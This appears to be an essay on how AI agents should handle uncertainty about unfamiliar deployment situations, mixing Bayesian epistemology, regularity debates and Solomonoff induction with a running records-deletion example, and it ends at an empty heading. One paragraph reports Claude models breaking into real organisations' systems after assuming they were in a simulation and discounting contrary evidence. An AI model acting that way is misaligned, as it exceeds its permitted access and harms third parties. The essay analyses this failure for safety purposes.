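# How an AI system should represent uncertainty about situations it has never encountered

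## What does it mean for an AI system to face a situation it has never met?

Developers train an AI system in one set of situations, and people then use it in others. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and they call an input or situation out-of-distribution when it is unlike those in the training data. The deployment context is the situation in which someone uses the trained system, including facts the system cannot observe, such as whether the file it is about to delete has a backup.

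Many shifts are mundane. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* mentions neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia on X-rays from a single hospital and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. It also describes an agent that played the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent came to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the training data did not distinguish between them.

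Plaut argues that developers cannot train a system on every situation because a general environment has too many possible scenarios to cover. The world also keeps changing, so a system may meet a situation that did not exist when it was trained. Developers also cannot rely on the system to extend what it has learned correctly. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and now finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with the robot's training. Its developers could add vases to the training data, but the same problem would remain for other things missing from that data.

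In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents with higher stakes. Claude models were working on security exercises that their instructions described as simulations without internet access. A misconfiguration had given the models real internet access, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Many of the models' training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias them towards assuming a simulation when uncertain. That is probably only part of the explanation, since Anthropic also found that some of the models discounted good evidence that the systems were real.

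### The records example

In a simpler example, an agent clears old records for companies. In every training environment the records were copies, so a wrong deletion did no lasting harm. A company now uses the agent on its own system, where the records may be copies, as before (F, for familiar), or live (N, for new). The agent can clear all the records, clear some of them, ask a person first, or decline the job.

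| Option | Records are copies (F) | Records are live (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −90 |
| Partly act | 7.5 | −42.5 |
| Ask first | 6 | 6 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

Asking costs the agent 4 points of delay if the records are copies and saves it 96 if they are live.

To choose, the agent needs some measure of how likely N is. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and an agent's prior consists of the credences it holds before it sees the evidence in question. The standard rule for taking in evidence is conditioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states as follows. On learning E, an agent changes its credence in any proposition X to

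Cr′(X) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is not zero.

The agent drops the possibilities that E rules out and rescales its credences in the rest so that they add up to 1. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* has an example about a friend, Jan, who may be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. If the credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an agent who learns that Jan is not a conservative divides the first two by 0.8 and gets 0.625 and 0.375.

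The same reasoning applies to the records. Suppose the agent assigns a prior of 0.01 to N, the hypothesis that the system is live rather than a copy, and then notices that somebody edited a record within the last hour. If that happens on half of live systems and 2% of copied ones, the agent's credence in N rises to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0198), or about 0.20. A prior of zero would have stayed at zero, which is one reason to accept regularity, the principle that only impossible propositions may receive probability zero.

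The expected utility of an option is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic argument for choosing by it in 1954. As Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, recounts, Savage showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. Writing p for P(N), the options come to:

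- act: 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p
- partly act: 7.5(1 − p) − 42.5p = 7.5 − 50p
- ask first: 6
- decline: 0

Acting beats asking as long as 10 − 100p is more than 6, that is, as long as p is below 0.04. Above 0.04 the agent should ask. Partly acting never comes out on top, because it overtakes acting only when p exceeds 0.05, and by then asking is better than both. (Some rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities do favour it.)

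So the agent should delete the records at a credence of 0.039 and ask at 0.041. The arithmetic is easy once the agent has a credence, but it is hard to say where the credence would come from.

Two respectable methods of estimating the chance of live records lead the agent to opposite choices. The first is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an outcome that has occurred s times in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 24 training environments, all of them with copies, the rule puts the chance of live records at 1/26, which is low enough for the agent to act. After 10,000, it is about one in ten thousand. But the rule wrongly treats the new deployment as one more draw from the same pool. The developers may well have used copies because live records are dangerous to practise on, in which case a long run of copies is evidence of their caution and only very weak evidence about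 the company's system. The second method splits credence evenly between F and N because there is no reason to favour either. That gives 0.5, so the agent asks.

### Three grades of novelty

How much the training data can help an agent in a new situation depends on what is new about it. A learning system chooses among a set of descriptions of the world, called its hypothesis class. For example, an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and independent tosses has one hypothesis for every bias between 0 and 1. The learning problem is realizable if the true environment is in the class. A prior or model that gives the true environment no weight is misspecified.

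Much of the theory assumes realizability, meaning that the correct hypothesis is among those under consideration. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, describe this as an implicit assumption of standard Bayesianism. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, doubt that decision makers often have the correct model among those they consider. They compare the correct model to the phoenix in an old opera libretto, which everyone agrees exists but nobody can locate.

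The mildest kind of novelty is a new case that a known model covers. Examples are the next toss of the coin and a company with an unfamiliar filing scheme whose records are still copies. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses the term "approximation uncertainty" for the learner's uncertainty about how far its current hypothesis is from the best one in its class. More data shrinks this gap, and a consistent learner closes it in the limit.

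The problem is worse when the world lies outside the agent's hypothesis class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what happens to an estimate of a coin's bias if someone may swap the coin between tosses. In a more extreme case, the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each run, an agent that assumes a fixed bias and applies Laplace's rule will give a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up. The next run then lands entirely on the other side and is longer than all the previous runs combined, so the agent is as badly off after a million tosses as it was after fifteen.

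Misspecification need not be this harmful. If the coin simply alternated between heads and tails, the same agent would settle on 1/2, which is wrong but usable. However, the agent has no guarantee of a usable result without realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are smaller than the world they have to model, lists what can go wrong: credences may oscillate forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may fail. The failure can also be hard to notice. According to *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating uncertainty, a model that fits badly overestimates the noise in its data, so its own error looks like randomness in the world. Similarly, a records agent whose hypotheses all involved copies would treat a recent edit as a quirk of copied data.

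Using a larger model may not solve this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that deep neural networks can express so many functions that uncertainty about the choice of model class nearly disappears. But they add that this assumes, among other things, that training and test data do not differ strongly. They also note that flexible models have high approximation uncertainty where data is sparse. The records agent is in this position on a live system, where it has no data.

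The hardest kind of novelty is a possibility the agent has no concept of. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, a new rule for tossing the coin adds the outcome "invalid" to heads and tails. Similarly, if Jan is an anarchist and the person guessing Jan's politics has never heard of anarchism, no division of credence among liberal, centrist and conservative will be right. Theorists call this state unawareness. A misspecified agent may understand N but give it probability zero, whereas an unaware agent cannot give N any probability because it has no concept of N. The records agent avoids this difficulty because the payoff table gives it the concept of a live record. But if a court had ordered the company to preserve its files, the table would not help an agent that had no concept of a court order. More examples of ordinary copies would make the agent better at sorting copies, but they would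 not give it that concept.

### Chance, ignorance and ambiguity

Hüllermeier and Waegeman also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, as with the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and their example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may think both meanings equally likely, as with the two sides of the coin, but a dictionary would tell them what the word means and wouldn't help them predict the toss.

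The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is described. Two classes of object may overlap when the learner sees one feature but separate cleanly when it sees a second, so what looked like chance was missing information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the two-way view itself and proposes a replacement. The rough distinction is still good enough for the records, because whether they are live is already a fact that the agent does not know.

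*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data of the same kind can fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty, which textbooks often define as the part that more data removes. Young's construction has two kinds of input and a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For inputs of kind A, the label is a coin flip independent of the bit. For inputs of kind B, the label equals the bit. All the training data is of kind A, and the task is to predict a label of kind B. The uncertainty is entirely epistemic, since anyone who knew the bit would know the label. One example of kind B would remove it, but even a billion examples of kind A would not reduce it.

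The records agent is in a similar position. It could not learn whether this company's records are live by training in another thousand environments full of copies, but it could find out by asking an employee. Including live systems in the training mix would help only if they were common enough for the agent to encounter some. If one environment in 10,000 has live records, an agent trained in 1,000 environments has about a 90% chance of never having seen any.

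Young also found that a popular measure of ignorance can fail in such cases. Developers often train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign that they lack knowledge. Young trained sets of eight small networks on a noisy version of the problem, in which the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. (The nat is a unit of information; a fair coin flip carries 0.69.) The networks' measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training. They had all converged on the same hedged prediction, and their agreement was not evidence that they knew the answer.

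Even so, Young's problem specifies a prior, under which the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which no single probability is justified. A lack of knowledge does not always create ambiguity. The suit of a card lying face down from a well-shuffled pack is already fixed, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic, but 1/4 is plainly the right credence for hearts. Ambiguity does arise with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the description of the urn gives no reason to favour any value in that range.

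Formenti, following the economists Hansen and Marinacci, uses "ambiguity" more narrowly, for cases in which the decision maker is confident that one of the candidate probabilities is correct, as with the urn. Formenti uses "misspecification" for the worry that all the candidates are wrong. The records agent may have both problems, since it has no established probability for N and cannot be sure that "copies" and "live" are the only possibilities.

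Formenti also reports an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that applies to both recipes above. When neither observed frequencies nor a real symmetry supports a prior, any particular prior is arbitrary, and it may be more rational to admit this than to pick one for the sake of coherence. For the records agent, admitting it could mean holding a credal set, which is a range of probabilities for N instead of a single one. If that range ran from 0.001 to 0.2, it would include the threshold of 0.04, so the agent should delete the records at the lower end and ask at the upper end. Its training gives it no grounds for preferring either figure.

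## Must every possibility receive some positive probability?

Regularity is the principle that only impossible propositions get probability 0. It follows that only propositions that cannot be false get probability 1, because the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Statisticians have a closely related rule, called Cromwell's rule, that only propositions settled by logic alone should get a prior of 0 or 1. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

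The principle seems sensible for the records agent. The agent has never met a live system but cannot rule one out, so its credence in N should be above zero. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as "impossible", and a worse one arises when there are infinitely many possibilities.

### Kinds of possibility

Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* sorts versions of the principle by the kind of possibility involved. The philosopher Abner Shimony meant logical possibility, so in his version a rational agent gives credence 1 only to logical truths. David Lewis meant metaphysical possibility, which covers the ways things could really have been, and he reserved credence 0 for propositions that are true in no possible world of that kind.

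These versions differ on the claim that water is something other than H2O. The claim is logically possible, but many philosophers hold that nothing other than H2O could have been water. Lewis's version therefore lets somebody who knows no chemistry give the claim probability zero. That doesn't seem open-minded, since people had to discover by experiment what water is made of. Tang also finds both versions too strict in places. For example, a thinker can reasonably be certain that they exist, although neither logic nor metaphysics guarantees it.

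Alan Hájek, who does not accept regularity, states it in terms of doxastic possibility, which is possibility from the agent's own point of view. What the principle requires then depends on what it takes for an agent to rule something out. Tang objects that the principle permits too much if believing the opposite is enough. People who believe that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE could then give that belief credence 1, on evidence that falls well short of proof. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, instead counts a proposition as possible for an agent unless the agent is certain that it is false.

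The doxastic version has a gap that matters for trained systems. Suppose the developers of the records agent give it a description of the world in which every record is a copy of some kind. The agent then doesn't recognise a live system as a possibility, so it can assign N zero probability and still satisfy the doxastic version. It would violate the logical version, since no law of logic makes every record a copy.

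### Arguments for regularity

The most practical argument is that a prior of zero prevents learning. If P(N) = 0, then P(N and E) = 0, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Conditioning on any evidence E that had positive probability therefore gives 0/P(E) = 0. Lewis concluded that somebody with such a prior "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Even if the records agent watched customers edit the records all afternoon, its credence in N would stay at zero.

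By contrast, evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Suppose the agent starts with P(N) at one in a million and makes a series of independent observations, each ten times as likely on a live system as on a copy. Each observation multiplies the odds on N by ten, so the odds rise from 1 to 999,999 at the start to about even after six observations. After four observations, the agent's credence in N is about 0.01 and it still deletes the records. After five, its credence is about 0.09, which is above the threshold of 0.04, so it asks.

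Lewis also worried that an agent might observe something to which it had given probability zero. The formula for conditioning would then divide by zero, leaving the agent with no new credences.

Another argument treats credences as prices. An agent with credence p in a proposition regards p dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that an agent with credence zero would give the ticket away, losing a dollar if the proposition is true and gaining nothing if it is false.

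A zero probability can be harder to spot than this. In an example from *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), an agent has credence 0.5 in a claim A and also in "A and B". It sells for £5 a bet that pays £10 if A is true, and buys for £5 a bet that pays £10 if A and B are both true. If A is false, or if both are true, the agent breaks even. If A is true and B is false, it loses £10. The agent can lose but cannot win, because its credences leave no probability for A without B. The essay proves that a bettor can construct such bets against any credences that do not fit into a regular probability function.

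Easwaran replies that an agent can be willing to trade at any price better than its credence without being willing to trade at exactly its credence. This weaker assumption still supports the standard betting argument for the laws of probability, because the bettor can improve each price slightly and still leave an incoherent agent with a sure loss. But it does not support regularity, because the agent can turn down a bet priced at exactly zero on the grounds that it could lose and could not win.

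That reply works for free tickets, but it would not protect the company's records. With P(N) = 0, deleting has an expected utility of 10 and asking has 6. The agent has no tie to break, so the possible loss of 90 does not affect its choice.

Easwaran suspects that most people support regularity because of a simpler idea, that something that might happen is more likely than something that cannot. A contradiction has probability zero, so if likelier things always get higher numbers, anything possible must get more than zero. The comparison is attractive even to people who doubt that likelier things must always get higher numbers. DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, argues for a weak version of regularity that concerns only which events an agent should be more confident in.

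### When there are too many possibilities

At most countably many mutually exclusive possibilities can have positive real probability. (A set is countable if its members fit on a list with a first, a second, a third and so on, perhaps without end.)

To see why, note that for any whole number n, fewer than n possibilities can have a probability above 1/n, since n of them would have a total probability above 1. For example, at most one possibility has a probability above 1/2, and at most two have a probability above 1/3. We can therefore list the possibilities above 1/2, then any new ones above 1/3, then any new ones above 1/4, and so on, adding only finitely many at each stage. Every positive number is greater than 1/n for some n, so the list eventually reaches every possibility with positive probability.

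The real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, so an agent with one hypothesis for each possible bias of a coin must give nearly all of them probability zero. Here the zeros are harmless, because the agent can still give positive probability to intervals. Laplace's rule, for example, comes from a prior that spreads probability evenly over the biases, so each interval has a probability equal to its length. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, an agent with this prior has a credence of about 0.96 that the bias lies between 0.27 and 0.33. Its credence that the bias is exactly 0.3 is still zero, but no finite number of tosses could distinguish 0.3 from biases sufficiently close to it.

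Even a countably infinite set causes difficulty if the agent has to treat all its members alike. In a fair lottery with tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, if each ticket has the same positive real probability, however small, the probabilities of enough tickets will add up to more than 1. The agent can give every ticket a positive real probability only if it favours some tickets over others, for example by giving ticket k a probability of 1/2^k.

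Easwaran calls a proposition "minuscule" if the agent cannot rule it out but any positive real number is too high a probability for it. One of his examples is a dart thrown at random at a board. For any n, the vertical line through the board's centre lies inside a strip that takes up 1/n of the board, so the probability that the dart's exact centre hits the line is below every positive real number. A more realistic example is the proposition that a physical constant has a particular exact value, since measurements narrow the constant to a range and never to a point.

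### Infinitesimal probabilities

Lewis and Skyrms proposed to preserve regularity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson showed how to extend the real numbers to a larger system, the hyperreals, that includes infinitesimals and keeps the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

The proof that infinitesimals exist is short. It starts with all the true statements about the real numbers that a suitable formal language can express. It then adds a new symbol c, the statement that c is positive, and, for each positive real number, the statement that c is smaller than it. Any finite selection of these statements mentions only finitely many real numbers, so some ordinary real number is small enough to stand in for c. By the compactness theorem of logic, if every finite selection can be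 true together, so can the whole collection, and c is then an infinitesimal because it is positive but smaller than every positive real number.

Every point on a line can have the same positive probability if probabilities can be hyperreal numbers. Howson notes in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* (2016) that Bernstein and Wattenberg constructed such a distribution in 1969.

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not solve the problem. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin once a second for ever. Let H1 be the event that every toss lands heads, and H2 the event that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. H1 occurs if the first toss lands heads and H2 occurs. The tosses are independent, so

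P(H1) = ½ × P(H2).

But H2 is also an endless run of heads with the same coin, and it merely starts a second later. Williamson concludes that the two events are equally probable:

P(H1) = P(H2).

It follows that P(H1) is half of itself, so it must be zero. The argument also applies to infinitesimals, because they obey the same rules of arithmetic. Endless heads is as possible as any other sequence, so regularity fails.

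Williamson supports the second equation by imagining another fair coin, first tossed at the same time as the original coin's second toss. Endless heads on the new coin seems exactly as likely as H1, since it is the same experiment started a second later, and exactly as likely as H2, since the two series of tosses happen at the same times.

Howson objects that H1 and H2 do not have the same structure, because they contain different numbers of sequences. In the usual mathematical model, an event is a set of complete sequences of tosses. H1 contains only the sequence in which every toss is heads, while H2 contains two sequences, because the first toss could have been heads or tails. He thinks Williamson's example instead refutes the theorem that shifting an event along a series of independent and identical trials leaves its probability unchanged. That theorem holds for real-valued probabilities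 but can fail for hyperreal ones.

Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, replies that Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them. Each toss in H1 corresponds to the next toss in H2, with the same coin and the same intervals. If the laws of physics are the same at all times and chances depend only on those laws and the local circumstances, then an endless run of heads is no more likely if it starts a second later. Parker gives the same answer to Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, who suspect that Williamson mixed up probabilities from two different models. Parker reads Williamson as claiming that any single accurate model must treat physically similar events alike.

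The mathematics does not settle this dispute. Regular hyperreal distributions exist, as Howson insists, but any in which the tosses are fair and independent makes H2 twice as likely as H1. Defenders of regularity therefore have to accept that a delay of one second can double a chance, or at least a rational credence.

Parker also gives an argument that doesn't need an endless series of tosses. Suppose we mark a point on a circle, then a point one radian further round, and so on forever. No two marks coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the whole set of marks by one radian gives the same set without its starting point. Now suppose we choose a point on the circle at random, so that rotating a set doesn't change its probability. The set of marks then has the same probability with or without its starting point, so the starting point has probability zero. Parker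 concedes that nobody has an uncontroversial physical example of a perfectly symmetrical process, and a committed defender of regularity can deny that there could be one. But such a process is at least as easy to imagine as a fair infinite lottery, which some defenders of infinitesimals want their theory to cover.

Alexander Pruss raised a different problem in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2013) by proving that a large enough domain has no regular probabilities, even with hyperreal values. Suppose we put the possible outcomes in some order, and for each outcome x consider the event that the actual outcome comes before x. If y comes later than x, the event for y contains x as well as everything in the event for x. Since x has positive probability, the event for y must be more probable. Each outcome therefore corresponds to a different probability, so there must be at least as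 many probability values as outcomes. If every set of outcomes must have a probability, then no number system can provide regular probabilities for a domain with more outcomes than the system has numbers. The same holds for an infinite domain with exactly as many outcomes as the system has numbers.

Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments*, thinks this misconceives the role of the numbers, because nobody has to choose one number system for all purposes. A theorist can look at the events first and then pick a system of hyperreals large enough to measure them, and such a system always exists. This seems a fair answer to Pruss, but it makes the infinitesimals look more like a theorist's choice of measuring scale than a feature of anybody's beliefs.

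Easwaran argues that hyperreals cannot be a feature of anybody's beliefs. Suppose somebody tries to calculate the infinitesimal probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss forever. Hyperreal systems contain infinitely large whole numbers. If M is one of these, a run of M heads has a probability of apparently 1/2^M. That run includes every ordinary toss, so endless heads must be at least as likely. But for any infinitesimal, there is an infinite M for which 1/2^M is larger. Every infinitesimal is therefore too small to be the probability of endless heads, and every positive real number is too large. Easwaran's explanation is that the ordinary whole numbers cannot be picked out as a set within a hyperreal model, so nobody can use the model to calculate the probability of an event that depends on them.

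An agent could still assign an infinitesimal without calculating it, but Easwaran asks what would make that infinitesimal the agent's credence. If credences depend on physical facts, and real numbers describe those facts, then some function must map those real numbers to hyperreal credences. No one can prove that such a function exists from the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. Easwaran finds it implausible that the relation between a physical agent and its credences is so complex. The argument applies only to Robinson's hyperreals, and Easwaran allows that simpler kinds of infinitesimal might do better.

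However, infinitesimals of any kind have a more basic drawback for a learning agent. Suppose the records agent's prior for N is infinitesimal. An observation that is ten times likelier under N multiplies the odds by ten, but ten times an infinitesimal is still an infinitesimal. Six such observations, or six million, leave the probability of N below every positive real number. The prior satisfies regularity, but ordinary evidence can no more raise it to an ordinary level than it could raise a prior of zero. Easwaran points out that only evidence that itself had an infinitesimal or zero probability could do so.

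### Allowing zeros and adding structure

Easwaran prefers to keep the real numbers, allow some possible propositions to have credence zero, and record the missing distinctions elsewhere. One place for them is conditional probability. The usual approach defines P(A | B), the probability of A given B, by the ratio in the conditioning formula, P(A and B)/P(B). Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi instead treated conditional probability as primitive, meaning that they did not define it in terms of anything else. They required that

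P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B).

If P(B) = 0, both sides are zero whatever P(A | B) is, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. An agent can then give probability zero to each of two points on a dartboard and still think them equally likely, given that the dart hit one of them. Rescorla (2024) discusses another way to condition on evidence of probability zero, which uses "regular conditional distributions". (The word "regular" has a different meaning there.)

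Primitive conditional probabilities remove Lewis's worry about dividing by zero. Easwaran also uses them to answer the charge of stubbornness. If agents can learn propositions to which they gave credence zero, then learning one can raise another from zero to a high credence. If they cannot, Easwaran sees nothing stubborn in keeping those propositions at credence zero.

This is convincing for points on a dartboard but much less so for the records agent. With P(N) = 0, the equation above becomes P(N | edit) × P(edit) = 0. Since a recent edit has positive probability, P(N | edit) must be zero. Learning of the edit ought to make the agent more suspicious, but its credence in N cannot rise.

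Lexicographic probabilities store the extra information in a ranked list of probability functions. John Kemeny described a version in 1955, and Bas van Fraassen and Joseph Halpern later generalised it. The first function gives the agent's current credences, and every possible proposition has positive probability in some function on the list. When the agent learns E, it deletes the functions that gave E probability zero and conditions the rest on E.

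Suppose the records agent has a list of two functions. The top one gives F credence 1, and the one below gives N credence 1. Recent edits occur on 2% of copied systems, so finding an edit doesn't rule out the top function, and the agent's credence in F stays at 1. A hundred independent signs of that kind would still have a positive probability under the top function, 0.02^100, and would leave that credence unchanged. If the agent then saw something with probability zero under the top function, it would delete that function and become certain of N at once. The agent can change its mind only when evidence strictly refutes its first hypothesis, and most evidence in real deployments is merely improbable. Easwaran considers it largely a question of terminology whether such an agent satisfies regularity, since N has probability zero in one function and positive probability in the other.

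Events can also differ in which outcomes they contain. The event that the dart hits a given point contains one outcome, while an impossible event contains none. Easwaran suggests that A may count as likelier than B if A has the higher probability or if B is a proper part of A. Easwaran also suggests comparing P(A | A or B) with P(B | A or B). Either test makes every possible event likelier than an impossible one, even if both have probability zero.

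Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, found a counterexample to both of Easwaran's tests. Suppose somebody picks a number at random between 0 and 1. Compare the event that it lies between 0.1 and 0.2, including 0.1 but not 0.2, with the event that it lies between 0.8 and 0.9, including both ends. If the lower interval included 0.2, the two events would be equally likely, because the intervals are equally long. Leaving out 0.2 removes a possible outcome, so if the possible is always likelier than the impossible, the first event must be slightly less likely than the second. But neither event is likelier by Easwaran's tests, because both have credence 0.1, each has credence 0.5 given that one of them occurs, and neither interval is part of the other.

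Thong suggests that supporters of the tests could either treat passing one as sufficient but not necessary for an event to be more likely, or look for a better test. *Not staying regular?* (Thong 2025) makes the second option look less promising. It considers a general kind of test, built from relations between sets and comparisons of real-valued credences. Thong shows that no such test can work if an agent must be more confident in whichever event has the higher conditional credence, and if two particular orderings of the events in a lottery over the whole numbers are both rational. Pruss reaches a related conclusion in *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities*, arguing that primitive conditional probabilities cannot generate comparative ones. Another option is to change the rules for comparing events. *A Note on Comparative Probability*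 proposes weaker rules that are consistent with regularity.

Thong's and Pruss's results count against the idea that real-valued credences, suitably supplemented, capture every comparison people want to make. They matter less for choice, because the comparison in Thong's 2023 example depends on a single point in a continuum, and a difference that small could affect what an agent does only if its options had exactly equal expected utilities.

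### What a finite agent can do

A finite agent can avoid most of these difficulties because it has to write each hypothesis as a finite string of symbols, and there are only countably many such strings. It can give a probability of 1/2 to the first hypothesis on its list, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, which gives every hypothesis a positive real probability. Universal priors do something similar for very large classes of computable hypotheses.

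Such an agent will still give probability zero to some possible events. If all its hypotheses about a coin treat the tosses as independent, with a bias strictly between 0 and 1, it gives probability zero to an endless run of heads. But it only sees finitely many tosses, and every finite sequence has positive probability under each of those hypotheses, so it never has to divide by zero when it updates. So even if regularity fails for events in general, a finite agent can and should give a positive prior to every hypothesis it considers that finite evidence could favour.

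In practice, rounding can turn a small positive probability into zero. Standard double-precision arithmetic, which most scientific software uses, rounds positive numbers below about 10^−324 to zero. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 1,100 times in a row is smaller than that. A program that multiplies probabilities directly can therefore assign a hypothesis zero probability by accident, and conditioning will never raise it. Programmers usually avoid this by storing the logarithms of probabilities instead.

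*Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025) raises a different objection, which doesn't depend on infinity. An agent that gave some probability to every coherent hypothesis would have to keep track of an enormous number of them. Exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast for every large problem. Greco suggests that a limited agent should first build a "small world", a model containing only what seems relevant to the problem, and then use probabilities within that model. On this view, open-mindedness depends mostly on what the agent includes in the model, and Greco doubts that a formal principle can capture it. The records table is a small world with two states. An agent could give N a substantial credence and still be closed-minded if it ignored an obvious third possibility, such as a court order to preserve the files. Greco's objection is a reason not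 to require an agent to consider every coherent hypothesis, but it doesn't justify giving zero probability to a hypothesis already in the model.

Regularity also leaves open how much probability a hypothesis should receive. Priors of one in a million and 0.05 for N both satisfy the principle, but the records agent deletes the records with the first and asks with the second. At one in a million, deleting has an expected utility of 9.9999, against 6 for asking. A recent edit is 25 times as likely on a live system as on a copy, so finding one raises the agent's credence in N only to about 0.000025. The agent would need four independent signs of that strength before it asked, and it would probably have deleted the records before it saw the second. An agent with a credal set has a similar problem, because an event can have a lower probability of zero and a positive upper probability.

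## Is a prior that covers very many hypotheses enough?

A finite agent can give positive probability to every hypothesis on a list. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior about as broad as possible, covering every process a computer could simulate. If an agent could use such a prior, misspecification might seem to be a problem only for agents with narrower priors.

### Solomonoff's mixture

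Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets out the construction. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability ν(x) to every finite string of symbols x, and has a prior weight w(ν). The agent's own probability for x is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x).

In Solomonoff's version the sum runs over all computable hypotheses, and the weight of ν is 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The prior favours simple hypotheses, in line with Occam's razor. It also discards no hypothesis that is consistent with the observations, a principle that *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) credits to Epicurus.

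No term in the sum is negative, so if μ is the true process, ξ(x) is at least w(μ)μ(x). This inequality limits how badly the agent can predict. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened suffers a logarithmic loss of log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for p = 1/2 and about 6.6 bits for p = 1/100. Over a whole string the agent's losses add up to log₂(1/ξ(x)), and those of a forecaster who knew the truth add up to log₂(1/μ(x)). The difference is

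log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w(μ)).

A prior weight of 2^−100 therefore adds at most 100 bits to the agent's total loss, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction. If the true process is deterministic, the agent loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can do this at most 100 times.

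The coin whose runs keep doubling in length shows how much the extra hypotheses can help. After ten runs, or 1,023 tosses, the agent that assumes a fixed bias puts the chance of tails at about 2/3, and is about 95% sure that the chance is between 0.64 and 0.70. The next 1,024 tosses all land heads. The agent's probability for heads reaches 1/2 a third of the way through the run, and by the end the agent is even surer of the opposite bias. Its loss over the first 1,023 tosses is about 944 bits, only slightly less than the 1,023 bits it would have lost by always giving heads a probability of 1/2. After twenty runs the loss is about 963,000 bits. If a 100-bit program can generate the doubling runs, Solomonoff's mixture loses at most 100 bits on the whole infinite sequence.

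The mixture gives some protection even when the truth is not computable. The inequality holds for every string and with any computable predictor in place of μ, so no computable predictor can beat the mixture on any sequence by more than a constant factor (Young, 2026, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*). Suppose a coin's bias is a number that no program can calculate. Laplace's rule is computable and learns the bias anyway, so the mixture predicts the coin nearly as well as Laplace's rule does. This seems to be the best argument for the mixture, because it requires only that some computable method predicts well, not that any hypothesis is true.

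The mixture has two well-known drawbacks. No program can compute it, so a real system could only approximate it. The weights also depend on which universal Turing machine runs the programs, which is roughly a choice of programming language. Changing the machine changes the bound only by a constant, but Young notes that a bad enough choice can make the bound arbitrarily large.

For the records agent, a more serious limitation is that the bound measures bits of logarithmic loss, not damage. Compare the hypothesis that records are always copies with the hypothesis that they are copies in training and live in deployment. Both fit the training data perfectly, so training cannot change the ratio between their weights. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, the odds on it are about one in a million after 24 training environments and the same after 10,000. The agent therefore deletes the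 records. If they were live, the company loses its files, but the surprise adds only about 20 bits to the agent's logarithmic loss, well within what the theorem allows.

Young also adapts the mixture to learn from a training set of many separate sequences, and proves that its average excess error falls to zero as the set grows. That guarantee covers further sequences from the same source, so it doesn't extend to a company with live records, which is a different source.

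### Merging of opinions

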